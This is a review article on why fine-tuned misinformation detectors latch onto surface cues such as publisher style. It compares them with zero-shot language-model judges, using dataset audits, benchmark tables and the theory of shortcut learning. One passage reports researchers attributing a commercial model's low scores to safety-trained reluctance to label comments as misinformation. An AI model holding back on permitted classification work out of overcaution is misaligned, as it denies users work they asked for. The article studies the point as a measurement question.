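# Shortcut reliance in fine-tuned misinformation detectors and zero-shot language model judges

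## The two kinds of detector and the claim about shortcuts

Misinformation detection is the use of computers to tell true statements, posts and news articles from false ones. Much of the research treats it as text classification, in which a program takes an item's text and returns a label. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023) reviewed 248 well-cited papers and found that about 70% of those with performance figures reported accuracy above 80% on at least one task. It also found that the methods generalise poorly to material unlike their training data. A common explanation is that detectors pick up surface features of the training texts, such as an angry tone or a publisher's house style, and learn little about truth. Large language models that are given a question without such training may have less of this problem. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a very large difference of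 this kind, and its cause is still an open question.

### What a text-only detector receives and returns

A text-only detector receives the words of a text, without author, date, replies or search results. It returns one of two labels, real or fake, often with a probability. Some datasets use finer scales, such as the six grades used by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, which run from "true" down to "pants on fire".

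Labels in fake news detection do not always record whether an article is true. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) points out that some, such as satire, have no direct connection to truth. Many datasets also label articles by publisher, so every article from an unreliable outlet counts as fake, even if it is accurate. *Fake News Detection* (Raza, Paulen-Patterson and Ding, 2024) warns that this method can build the sources' biases into the data.

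Even with perfect labels, the text often doesn't contain enough information to judge a claim. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) had eight experts sort 1,230 claims from 29 datasets into those a system could assess as written, those it could assess with a web search, and those too vague to assess even with a search. Each expert put at least half of the claims outside the first group. One example is "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. Longer texts were easier to assess because they include more context.

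The second difficulty is that even a clear claim may not show in its wording whether it is true. "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki", an example from Wan and colleagues, has the same grammar and tone as the true sentence about Athens, so a reader needs to know about Greece to spot the error. Guo and colleagues conclude that a system working from surface patterns will miss well-presented misinformation, and Xiao and Mayer know of no robust feature of meaning alone that marks a statement as misinformation. Xiao and Mayer also report that some researchers disagree and hold that false texts have distinctive features, such as emotional language and a narrower vocabulary. If so, a text-only detector can do better than guessing on average, but it would be judging the writing style, which a careful liar can change.

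However, a language model can use stored knowledge as well as the text. If it has learned enough geography, it can reject the sentence about Thessaloniki without looking anything up, but it has no stored knowledge of last week's local news.

### Three set-ups, one news item

An invented item might read, "Eastmere council voted on Monday to close the town's only library, a disgraceful betrayal of local children." If the council in fact voted to keep the library open, the correct label is fake.

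The first set-up, a fine-tuned detector, starts from a pretrained encoder, a language model such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa that has learned from a large body of unlabelled text to turn text into numbers. The encoder splits the Eastmere item into words and pieces of words, passes them through its layers and produces a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the whole item. A small classifier on top, the "head", converts the vector into two probabilities, say 0.7 for real and 0.3 for fake. During training, the program compares this output with the correct label, fake, and adjusts the weights (the model's internal numbers) to raise the probability of fake. It repeats this over many labelled items. *BERT* (2018) describes fine-tuning as adjusting every weight, in the encoder as well as in the head.

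The second set-up is identical up to the vector, but training changes only the classifier. The notation of Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, makes the difference exact. Write the detector as

f(x) = v · g(x; B)

where x is the text, g the encoder with weights B, and v the weights of the head. Both methods start from the pretrained encoder weights B₀. Fine-tuning changes v and B together. The frozen method keeps B = B₀ and changes v alone. (The formula has the simplest possible head, a single linear layer; Wan and colleagues used a small neural network in its place.) The Eastmere item therefore has the same vector before and after training, and developers can compute it once and reuse it. Little accuracy need be lost: in one comparison in *BERT*, the best frozen features came within 0.3 points of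 full fine-tuning.

This second kind is a frozen-encoder detector. Its encoder does not change during training, but misleading labels can still affect its classifier. If the vector carries some trace of the words "disgraceful betrayal", the classifier can learn to use it. The term "trained detector" covers both kinds, since both learn from labelled examples of the task.

The third set-up is a zero-shot judge, which uses a large language model, such as Llama 3 or Mistral, without changing its weights. The user pastes the Eastmere item into a prompt and adds a question. Wan and colleagues told the model to check the claim and to output only "True" or "False", with "False" counting as a verdict of fake. The prompt contains no labelled examples to show what the makers of the dataset meant by fake. This follows the usage in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced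 GPT-3, where zero-shot means an instruction without demonstrations and few-shot means a prompt with worked examples, typically 10 to 100. A zero-shot model's pretraining data may still have included news and fact-checks of news.

A model is a trained detector if it has been fine-tuned on labelled examples, whatever its size. Raza and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B on labelled news articles, which made them trained detectors. A fine-tuned BERT classifier and a Llama 3 model prompted without such training therefore differ in size, design and pretraining text, as well as in whether they have learned from the labels.

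### Cues and shortcuts

A cue is any surface feature that a detector might use, such as sentiment, tone, word choice, topic or publisher style. The phrase "disgraceful betrayal" in the Eastmere item is a cue. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the text is true. The same cue can therefore be a shortcut in one dataset and fail to predict the label in another.

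Suppose a training set takes its fake items from angry blogs and its real ones from a sober news agency. A detector that labels every angry text as fake will do very well on that set, and will also label the Eastmere item correctly. If the item is cut down to "Eastmere council voted on Monday to close the town's only library," it is still false but no longer angry, so the detector labels it as real. The detector would also label an angry but accurate report of another library's closure as fake.

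The problem extends well beyond news. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its best-known example is an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails when the cow stands on a beach, because it had relied on grass to identify cows. In a toy example from the same paper, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the positions changed, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned location rather than shape.

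Their account narrows down the possible decision rules in steps. Only some rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on fresh test data from the same source. A rule that fails on the fresh data has merely overfitted. The rules that pass include the intended one (shape) and the shortcuts (location, or the number of white pixels, as the moons were smaller). An ordinary test set, made by randomly splitting one collection into training and test parts, cannot separate these because the shortcut holds in both parts. Only data that differ systematically from the training data can separate them. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a popular fake news corpus, applies the same idea to misinformation: a model can score highly by using patterns that go with the label in the dataset but not in the underlying task.

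### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of items that a detector labels correctly. The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing without reading the text, which is 50% when half of the items are fake. Unlike a score at chance, a score far below it, such as 10% on balanced data, shows that the detector is using something in the text but linking it to the wrong label.

Accuracy misleads when one class is much larger. With 90 real items and 10 fake ones, a program that always answers "real" reaches 90%. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1. For each class, precision is the share of the detector's verdicts for that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class that the detector finds. F1 combines the two:

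F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. The program that always answers "real" has an F1 of about 95% on real items and zero on fake ones, so its macro-F1 is about 47%. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) shows that guessing among n classes yields a macro-F1 of at most 1/n, which is 50% for two classes.

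The same drop in accuracy can look small or large depending on how it is measured. In one test by Wan and colleagues, which gave the texts a misleading sentiment, Llama 3's average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 52.6%. That is a drop of 6.2 percentage points, or about 11% of the original score. Neither figure accounts for chance, which was close to 50% on these mostly balanced datasets. Measured against 50%, Llama 3's lead over guessing fell from 8.8 points to 2.6, a loss of about 70%.

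### The claim and four explanations

Wan and colleagues compared two zero-shot judges, Mistral and Llama 3, with five trained detectors on 16 datasets. Two of the five were frozen-encoder detectors built on BERT and DeBERTa; the other three used methods meant to reduce bias. The judges were less accurate on the original texts, but shortcuts affected them far less. The researchers took this to suggest that large language models depend less on superficial correlations and can "capture deeper semantic signals". The first claim is a measurement, but the second is an interpretation that could be wrong even if the measurement is right.

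Earlier studies found similar patterns. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) covered other language tasks and found that GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt, did worse than trained models on clean test sets but better on adversarial ones, which are designed to cause errors. Raza and colleagues found that BERT-like models generally classified fake news better, while larger models were more robust to altered text, though all of their models were fine-tuned. The pattern is not universal. In *MANTIS* (2026), the average macro-F1 of four zero-shot judges on Chinese news fell from 69.45% to between 46% and 52% after changes to how the news was presented.

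At least four explanations could account for a smaller loss in zero-shot judges, and more than one may be true.

1. The judge never saw the misleading training data. A detector can learn a false link between tone and label only from examples that contain it, and a zero-shot judge gets no examples.

2. Larger pretraining gives the judge better understanding and more knowledge. It can then assess what a text claims, where a smaller model has little besides the wording to go on. This comes closest to the reading of Wan and colleagues.

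3. Fine-tuning overwrites useful pretrained knowledge. Kumar and colleagues found on ten image datasets that fine-tuning gave on average 2% higher accuracy than a classifier on frozen features when the test data resembled the training data, and 7% lower accuracy when they did not.

4. The judge scores so low to begin with that it has little to lose. Mistral and Llama 3 started at 53.9% and 58.8% in the tests by Wan and colleagues, against 78.1% for BERT and 80.2% for DeBERTa.

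## Scores on existing datasets and what they hide

Trained detectors usually score higher than zero-shot judges on ordinary test sets. That lead is hard to interpret because an accuracy figure doesn't separate two possible sources of it. In many misinformation datasets, a program can predict the labels without judging whether anything is true. A trained detector can also learn from its examples what the makers of a dataset meant by "fake", which is a legitimate advantage.

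### How shortcuts get into a dataset

The easiest way to label a large number of articles is to label their publishers. NELA-GT-2019, for example, holds about 1.18 million articles from 261 news sources, most with a reliability grade. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) left out sources with a mixed grade or none and applied each remaining source's grade to all of its articles, which gave 445,655 articles labelled real and 125,999 labelled fake. A detector that recognises publishers by their house style can match such labels perfectly, even when some of them are wrong for the individual article.

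Labelling each item separately doesn't prevent shortcuts if the real and fake items come from different sources. FakeNewsAMT, one of the 75 datasets in the survey by Thibault and colleagues, contains 480 articles. The real ones come from reputable news sites, and paid crowd workers made up the fake ones. In COVID-Fact, also in the survey, an algorithm generated the false claims. A detector can do well on either dataset by telling two kinds of writer apart.

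Topics and dates can also reveal a text's label. To test for this, Thibault and colleagues trained a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset, leaving out words such as "the". Those words predicted the label far too well in twelve datasets, six of short claims and six of longer texts. In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, nearly every tweet that mentions a politician is labeled false, though the labels vary more for tweets about Trump. Tweets with "Pfizer" or "Michigan" are consistently labeled false, and tweets with "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labeled true.

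Another of their tests used only the time of posting, which the first digits of a tweet's ID reveal. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, two collections of tweets, the first three digits were enough for an F1 above 80%. This can happen when researchers collect true and false items at different times. A text-only detector isn't given the ID, but it can use the news events of a period as a substitute for the date.

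A dataset can pass these tests and still contain shortcuts, because a detector reads far more than 40 words. FakeNewsAMT, for example, passed the keyword test even though it has two kinds of writer. The same flaws also affect many papers because researchers reuse the same few datasets. Xiao and Mayer found that about half of the papers on checking individual claims relied on PolitiFact data or on LIAR, a 2017 dataset of political statements. They warn that word-frequency models trained on LIAR are unlikely to work on current claims or on subjects other than politics.

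### An audit of the "Fake and Real News" corpus

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, by Yuvraj Verma, is the most detailed audit of a single dataset. It examines the "Fake and Real News" corpus, also known as ISOT, on which researchers routinely report accuracy above 98%. All 21,417 real articles come from the news agency Reuters, while the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged.

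Verma used simple word-count classifiers as a measuring tool. They give each word or two-word phrase in an article the weight

weight = (1 + ln tf) × (1 + ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)))

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the article, N the number of training articles and df the number of those that contain the word. The second factor is close to 1 for a word found in almost every article and about 5.6 for a word found in one article in a hundred, so rare words count for more. After adjusting for the length of the article, a linear classifier multiplies each weight by a coefficient learned from the labels and adds up the results. A total above a threshold means "fake". Such a program knows nothing about the world and ignores word order beyond pairs of words. If it scores near 100%, then telling the two classes apart takes no understanding of what the articles claim.

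The audit found three leaks, meaning routes by which the label reaches the classifier without any judgement of the content.

- Each article has a subject field. Real articles carry only the values "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and fake articles carry six different values, so the field gives away the label.
- The name Reuters appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- The corpus contains 6,251 duplicates. In an ordinary random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set.

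The table gives the F1 for the fake class (not macro-F1) of one of the classifiers, logistic regression, on held-out articles.

| What the classifier received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, no article text | 100% |
| Headline and body, nothing removed | 99.35% |
| Duplicates removed | 98.65% |
| Reuters name removed | 98.86% |
| Duplicates and Reuters name removed | 98.14% |
| The same, headline only | 92.65% |
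| The same, without the 100 strongest words | 96.00% |
| The same, without the 1,000 strongest words | 92.63% |
| The same, trained on only 543 articles | 93.34% |

Cleaning the text therefore lowered the score by only 1.2 points. The classifier did not need the word "Reuters" because the real and fake articles differ in editorial style throughout. The strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports. Those of a fake article included "video", "featured image" and "Getty Images", which come from web publishing. None of these words has any bearing on whether an article is true, and there are too many such words to delete.

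Verma then kept the corpus but changed the topics between training and testing. The training set paired Reuters political news with three of the fake categories, and the test set paired Reuters world news with the other three. The best word-count classifier's score fell from 99.05% to 80.67%, mostly because fake articles made up only 12% of the new test set, compared with 46% in the random split. When fakes are rare, the same rate of false alarms produces many more wrong "fake" verdicts for each correct one. When resampling restored the original share, the score was 94.27%. The classifier had still lost some of its ability to tell the classes apart, since average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fake articles above real ones across thresholds, fell from 99.95% to 94.75%.

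A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, did better on the random split (99.93%) and much worse on the new topics (25.92%), where it called almost every article fake. Restoring the original share of fakes raised its score to only 68.86%. Five training runs gave similar results. The model scored 99.95% on the validation articles because they came from the training topics. Developers use validation scores to choose between versions of a model, and doing so here would have favored this one despite its failure on new topics.

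Verma tested only one small transformer with one training recipe, and the subject fields may reflect sub-publications as well as topics, so splitting by subject probably changed more than the topic. The comparison still shows that a model better able to represent meaning does not necessarily use that ability when a publisher's style already predicts the label. Splitting by date had almost no effect on either model, presumably because the publishers kept their house styles over the period.

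### Held-out items and other datasets

All the scores in the table come from held-out items of the same dataset. As in the stars and moons example, such a test can rule out mere memorising if there are no duplicates, but it can't rule out a shortcut.

A test on another dataset is harder to pass with a shortcut, because the new dataset often has different publishers, topics and formatting. A good score is therefore better evidence of a general skill, unless the two datasets share sources. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the detector may have relied on a shortcut that no longer works, or the new dataset may cover unfamiliar subjects, contain much shorter texts or define "fake" differently.

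In Verma's last experiment, classifiers trained on the whole ISOT corpus judged 1,267 statements from LIAR. None scored higher than the 56.35% achieved by always answering "real". They ranked a random fake statement above a random real one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers clearly failed to transfer, but LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles average 415, so this test can't show how much of the failure comes from the change of source rather than the change in length.

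Xiao and Mayer base their finding that published methods generalise poorly partly on three replication studies, which they chose to represent different approaches in the literature. Where they could obtain the code and data, they could generally reproduce the published performance. The original scores were therefore mostly correct, but they don't show how well a detector will work elsewhere.

Kishi and colleagues used datasets of full articles, which avoids the problem of text length. They fine-tuned BERT separately on four datasets: ISOT, FakeNewsNet, a fake news dataset from Kaggle, and the publisher-labelled NELA-GT-2019. They ran each version on the test sets of the first three, and gave the same articles to two zero-shot judges, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows macro-F1, with scores on a detector's own dataset in bold.

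| Detector | Kaggle | FakeNewsNet | ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on Kaggle | **63.1%** | 43.7% | 81.6% |
| BERT trained on FakeNewsNet | 46.2% | **76.8%** | 48.2% |
| BERT trained on ISOT | 35.4% | 22.4% | **99.9%** |
| BERT trained on NELA-GT-2019 | 67.1% | 60.0% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1, zero-shot | 66.7% | 60.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, zero-shot | 43.9% | 36.0% | 64.2% |

The ISOT version has the best score on its own dataset and the worst on both of the others. On the Kaggle set, its accuracy was 54.8% and its macro-F1 was 35.4%, which are the scores a program would get by giving every article the same verdict. On FakeNewsNet, where about a quarter of the articles are fake, its accuracy was 28.5%, so it must have labelled most of them fake. This fits the audit, because a detector that has learned to recognise Reuters will treat everything else as fake.

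Differences in topic probably explain part of the other drops. FakeNewsNet is largely entertainment news, while the other three collections focus heavily on politics. Scores can also fall on a new collection labelled by the same rules. The NELA version scored 78.7% on held-out articles from 2019 but 61.3% on NELA-GT-2020, which has 519 sources compared with 261 in the earlier collection, so both the year and the mix of publishers had changed.

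### Trained detectors against zero-shot judges

In the same table, the three BERT versions trained on Kaggle, FakeNewsNet and ISOT averaged about 80% on their own datasets, and Llama 3.1 averaged about 71% on the same articles. When the BERT versions were tested on one another's datasets, their average fell to about 46%, and Llama 3.1 beat them in all six pairings. Kishi and colleagues suggest that large language models rely less on cues specific to one dataset because they have learned from very large and varied text collections.

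That explanation is plausible, but the table can't confirm it. A zero-shot judge isn't fine-tuned on any of the datasets, so it has no advantage on one that it could lose on the others. The differences between its scores show only that some datasets are easier for it than others. Its pretraining data may also have included some of the articles.

In the same table, however, the BERT version trained on NELA-GT-2019 did about as well as Llama 3.1 on Kaggle and FakeNewsNet and 11 points better on ISOT, although it was trained on no labels from any of the three. Adding the NELA articles to the smaller training sets raised cross-dataset scores by 27 points on average and lowered scores on a detector's own dataset by only 0.7 points. So a small fine-tuned detector can transfer about as well as a large zero-shot judge if its training data are broad enough. NELA's 261 sources may include outlets that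 also appear in the smaller datasets, in which case some of this transfer would come from recognising publishers. Zero-shot judges are not always reliable either, since GPT-OSS-20B did badly on every dataset and was strongly biased towards calling articles fake.

A larger benchmark seems to favour fine-tuning much more strongly. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, by Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, uses ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. Three cover fake news, and the others cover strongly partisan news, political leaning and harmful tweets. The table compares the best fine-tuned model with the best of three zero-shot judges (Llama 3.1, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5), all given the benchmark's general prompt. The scores are F1 averaged across classes, weighted by class size.

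| Fake news dataset | Best fine-tuned model | Best zero-shot judge |
|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsNet (English) | 94.5% | 55.1% |
| Fake.br (Portuguese) | 97.6% | 30.4% |
| Spanish Fake News Corpus | 86.3% | 46.9% |

The zero-shot scores should be read with caution because the judges' accuracy on the Portuguese and Spanish datasets was between 14.5% and 33.5%, far below chance for balanced datasets. A judge that couldn't tell real news from fake would score near chance, so inability alone doesn't explain these results, although Maggini and colleagues conclude that small language models can't make proper use of their world knowledge for this task. A score of 14.5% means either that the judge had the distinction mostly backwards or that something went wrong with the outputs. The researchers counted answers in an unusable format as errors, which lowers accuracy, but they report few such answers.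 A mix-up between the two labels would also lower accuracy. Until the cause is known, the size of these gaps is weak evidence of how well the judges recognise fake news.

The English results raise a similar doubt. Llama 3.1 had an accuracy of 32.9% on FakeNewsNet in this benchmark and 63.7% in the tests by Kishi and colleagues. One likely reason is that the benchmark's items average about 16 tokens, roughly the length of a headline, while Kishi and colleagues supplied titles and full articles. The prompts also differed. The gap of about 30 points between the two tests is as large as many of the reported gaps between trained detectors and zero-shot judges.

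A model that uses only a shortcut can outscore a more capable one. Thibault and colleagues asked GPT-4 for verdicts on most of their claim datasets, without examples or a web search. Its F1 ranged from 33.4% on PHEME, a set of online rumours, to 89.2% on FEVER, a set of claims that can be checked against Wikipedia. GPT-4 reached 66.5% on Twitter15 and 55.8% on Twitter16, while the random forest that saw only three digits of the tweet's ID scored above 80% on both.

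### Learning what the labels mean

Shortcuts are only one reason that training on a dataset's labels helps. Dataset makers have to decide whether satire counts as fake and what to do with a true sentence quoted in support of a false story. A trained detector can learn these decisions from examples, while a zero-shot judge has to guess them from a word or two in the prompt.

Thibault and colleagues gave GPT-4 a web search tool and had two experts read its reasoning in cases where its verdict disagreed with the label. On LIAR-New, a newer set of PolitiFact claims, the experts agreed that the reasoning was valid in 55 of 100 such cases and invalid in 30. On MM-COVID, a set of claims about the pandemic, they agreed that it was valid in 39 of 70 and invalid in 3. One LIAR-New statement was labeled "false" because it had accompanied a fake video, but it didn't mention the video and was true when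 read alone. For the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place", GPT-4 objected that Vietnam is a country and not just a place. Accuracy scores based on such labels understate how well the judge reasons. They also make a trained detector look better by comparison if it has learned how the dataset treats such cases.

The effect is especially clear in *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The study uses 900 Reddit comments responding to three claims that PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false: that one couple owns almost all the water in California, that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against COVID-19, and that a man's knuckle tattoos proved he belonged to a gang. The task was to sort the comments into those that spread the claim ("belief"), those that correct it ("fact-check") and all others. This differs from judging whether a text is true, but the study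 compares fine-tuned encoders with recent commercial models on the same test items.

In each of five rounds, the researchers trained on 720 comments and tested on the other 180. Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 62%, and the best of seven zero-shot models, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 50%. Larger models didn't always do better, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42%. Most of RoBERTa's lead came from the belief class, where its F1 was 52%, against 34% for Haiku and 17% for Sonnet.

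The belief class had an unusual definition, though. For the water claim, the annotators' guide described it as public outrage, hostility to billionaires and calls to action. For the bleach claim, it included ridicule and political humour. RoBERTa was trained on hundreds of examples labelled using these definitions, while the zero-shot models received only the phrase "spreads misinformation", which few readers would apply to a joke about Trump and bleach.

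Lee and colleagues also tried more specific labels, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the water claim, and converted the answers back into the three classes.

| Macro-F1 by claim | Water | Bleach | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, general labels | 38% | 46% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, specific labels | 65% | 52% | 54% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 69% | 62% | 56% |

The new wording almost closed the gap on the tattoo claim and removed most of it on the water claim, with no change to the model. The researchers attribute Sonnet's low score under the general labels to its safety training, which may make it reluctant to label a comment as misinformation. That could be part of the reason, but the improvement suggests that much of the problem was the wording of the labels. The researchers wrote the specific labels after reading the annotated comments, so the comparison is not a pure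 zero-shot test. With the new labels, Haiku improved on the water claim but did worse on the other two.

Surface features may also have contributed to RoBERTa's lead. Its test comments all concern the same three claims as its training comments, and outrage is easy to recognise from word choice. However, the annotators defined one class partly by outrage, so responding to it is legitimate, whereas "Getty Images" in the ISOT corpus is not part of the definition of fake news. Relying on either cue raises the score on held-out items and can fail on another dataset. To separate the two cases, an experiment has to keep the label definition fixed and change only the cue, for instance by reversing its association with the label between training and testing.

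## Theory: why training on labels favours a surface cue

Reversing a cue lowers a detector's score only if training has made its verdicts depend on that cue. The standard training method makes verdicts depend on any cue that predicts the labels well enough, and a short calculation shows how predictive the cue must be.

### What the training loss rewards

Let y be +1 for an item labelled fake and −1 for one labelled real, and let f(x) be the detector's score for text x, where a positive score means fake. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-loss. For one item it is

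loss = ln(1 + exp(−y × f(x))) = −ln p

where p is the probability that the detector assigns to the correct label. The detector that gave the Eastmere item a 0.3 probability of being fake has a loss of 1.20 on it. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all training items as small as possible.

Nothing in the formula refers to truth except the label itself. One detector may answer "fake" because the council voted to keep the library open, and another because of the words "disgraceful betrayal". If they are equally confident, they have the same loss. The rule for updating the head is just as indifferent. If g_j(x) is the j-th number in the text's vector and v_j is its weight, one training step changes the weight by

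change in v_j = η × (1 − p) × y × g_j(x)

where η is a small constant, the learning rate. Any number that tends to have the same sign as the label gains weight, whatever it stands for.

If a cue matches the label in every training item, a rule based on the cue and a rule based on the content can fit the data equally well. The data then don't identify the intended rule, so something else has to determine which one a model learns. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built 20 such tasks from English sentences in *Learning Which Features Matter*. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences in the other class had neither feature. Each test sentence had only one of the two.

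Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. The public version, pretrained on roughly 30 billion words, followed the grammatical feature more often, though not consistently. Most of the smaller versions were able to represent the grammatical feature, since they could learn it when it was the only one available. Pretraining can therefore lead a model to favour the intended feature, but a verb ending is much easier to detect than a false claim.

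### A cue at 95% against content at 70%

Usually neither signal is perfect. Suppose that tone predicts the correct label for 95% of training items, with angry meaning fake and calm meaning real. A content signal, such as whether the claim matches stored knowledge, predicts the correct label for 70%. Half of the items are fake, and the two signals' errors are independent.

Code each signal as +1 when it points to fake and −1 when it points to real. The score with the lowest average loss gives each signal its log-odds, the logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong:

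- weight of the cue = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94
- weight of the content = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

When the cue and the content disagree, the cue determines the label because it contributes 2.94 to the score and the content only 0.85. An angry item whose content suggests it is real scores 2.94 − 0.85 = 2.09, which is an 89% probability of fake. The detector's label therefore matches the cue on every item. This makes it 95% accurate on the training data and on any test set with the same pairing, but 5% accurate on a test set that reverses the pairing. A detector using only the content would be 70% accurate on both test sets, but its average training loss would be 0.61, compared with 0.20 for the cue alone and 0.18 for both signals. Adding the content to the cue therefore reduces the loss only slightly.

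The table repeats the calculation for weaker cues, with the content still at 70%. In the last column, the test set reverses the cue, so a cue that agreed with 80% of the labels in training agrees with 20% in the test.

| Cue's agreement in training | Weight of the cue | Signal that wins conflicts | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | Cue | 95% | 5% |
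| 80% | 1.39 | Cue | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 0.85 | Neither (tie) | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | Content | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 0 | Content | 70% | 70% |

Below 70%, the cue still shifts the detector's confidence but no longer changes any verdict. The switch is this abrupt only because the example has two signals with two values each. With more content signals, their combined weight could exceed that of a strong cue. Four independent signals at 70%, for example, have a combined weight of 3.39. But real texts also contain many cues, as the thousand or so telltale words in the ISOT corpus show.

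A detector's reliance on a surface cue depends on how much it can tell from the content. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, Llama 3 averaged 58.8% on the original texts. If that is a fair measure of what a language model can judge from those texts, a cue would need to match only about 59% of the training labels for the detector to follow the cue when it conflicts with the content.

### Why the argument does not apply to a zero-shot judge

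A zero-shot judge is not fine-tuned on the dataset, so it would give the same verdict on a test item whether the training set paired anger with fake news in 95% of cases or 5%.

This protection doesn't require understanding, since a program that guesses at random has it too. Passing a reversal test therefore doesn't show that a zero-shot judge evaluates what a text claims. Fine-tuning the model also ends the protection. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training a language model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit moved its answers to the right on unrelated political topics.

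A judge can still have a built-in preference, which is a tendency to call texts with a certain cue real or fake even before any task training. Suppose a judge calls 60% of fake items and 40% of real items fake when the tone is neutral. An angry tone raises both rates by 10 percentage points, and a calm tone lowers both by 10. The judge's accuracy on balanced neutral items is 60%. If all the fake items are angry and all the real ones calm, accuracy rises to 70%, and if the tones are swapped, it falls to 50%, although the judge has learned nothing from the dataset. Testing both pairings would expose such a preference, because accuracy would rise in one and fall in the other.

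There is evidence that pretraining leaves preferences of this general kind. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) prompted language models with examples that fitted more than one task and found that pretraining had strongly biased them towards some tasks. GPT-3, for instance, tended to interpret ambiguous examples as being about sentiment rather than topic, according to a summary in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). Trained detectors can inherit preferences too. *LEVI* (2024) cites a proof that fine-tuning on data without a misleading feature may not remove the influence the feature gained in pretraining.

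### When the content would have been enough

In the worked example, the model relies on the cue because it predicts the labels better than the content does. Networks can also rely on a cue when the content predicts the labels perfectly. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains such cases by distinguishing how reliably a feature predicts the labels from how easily a model can extract it.

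A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) puts the two together. Its input has one number of size β_c that always has the sign of the label (the content) and one of size β_s that has the right sign in a share α of the items (the cue). A linear model trained by gradient descent follows the cue when

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

With α at 95%, the cue needs to be only about 1.11 times as large as the content signal, even though the content signal always predicts the correct label.

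Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this bias with features that differ in complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. A simple feature needs one piece, which in misinformation detection would put fake items on one side and real items on the other. In a complex feature, the two classes alternate in bands along a line, and separating seven bands takes six pieces.

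In one of their experiments, the simple feature predicted only 95% of the labels, while each of many complex, seven-band features predicted all of them. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to 50%, so they had not used the more predictive features. With the simple feature removed from the data, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

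Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, a different loss (hinge loss) and artificial data in which one simple and one three-band feature each predict every label. Almost all the weight goes to the simple feature, while the weight on the other stays close to its random starting value. Their experiments used artificial data and images but no text, and they only hypothesised that real shortcuts are the simple features. The hypothesis fits the ISOT corpus, where a linear classifier on word counts can pick out a Reuters report, whereas checking whether Thessaloniki is the capital of Greece requires combining the words with a stored fact. But nobody can yet measure how simple a feature the truth of a news item is, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that work on simplicity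 bias has relied on semi-synthetic data because there is no general definition of a feature.

Gradient starvation is a possible mechanism. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory for cross-entropy. It arises from the factor (1 − p) in the update rule, which means that an item the detector already classifies confidently barely changes the weights. In the worked example, the average push on the content weight is 0.20 (times the learning rate) at the start, when every p is 0.5. If the detector learns the cue first, the push drops to 0.038. The detector then learns the content about five times more slowly, although in this simple model it still learns it eventually.

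*Gradient Starvation* proves that when a network does not learn two features independently, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights.

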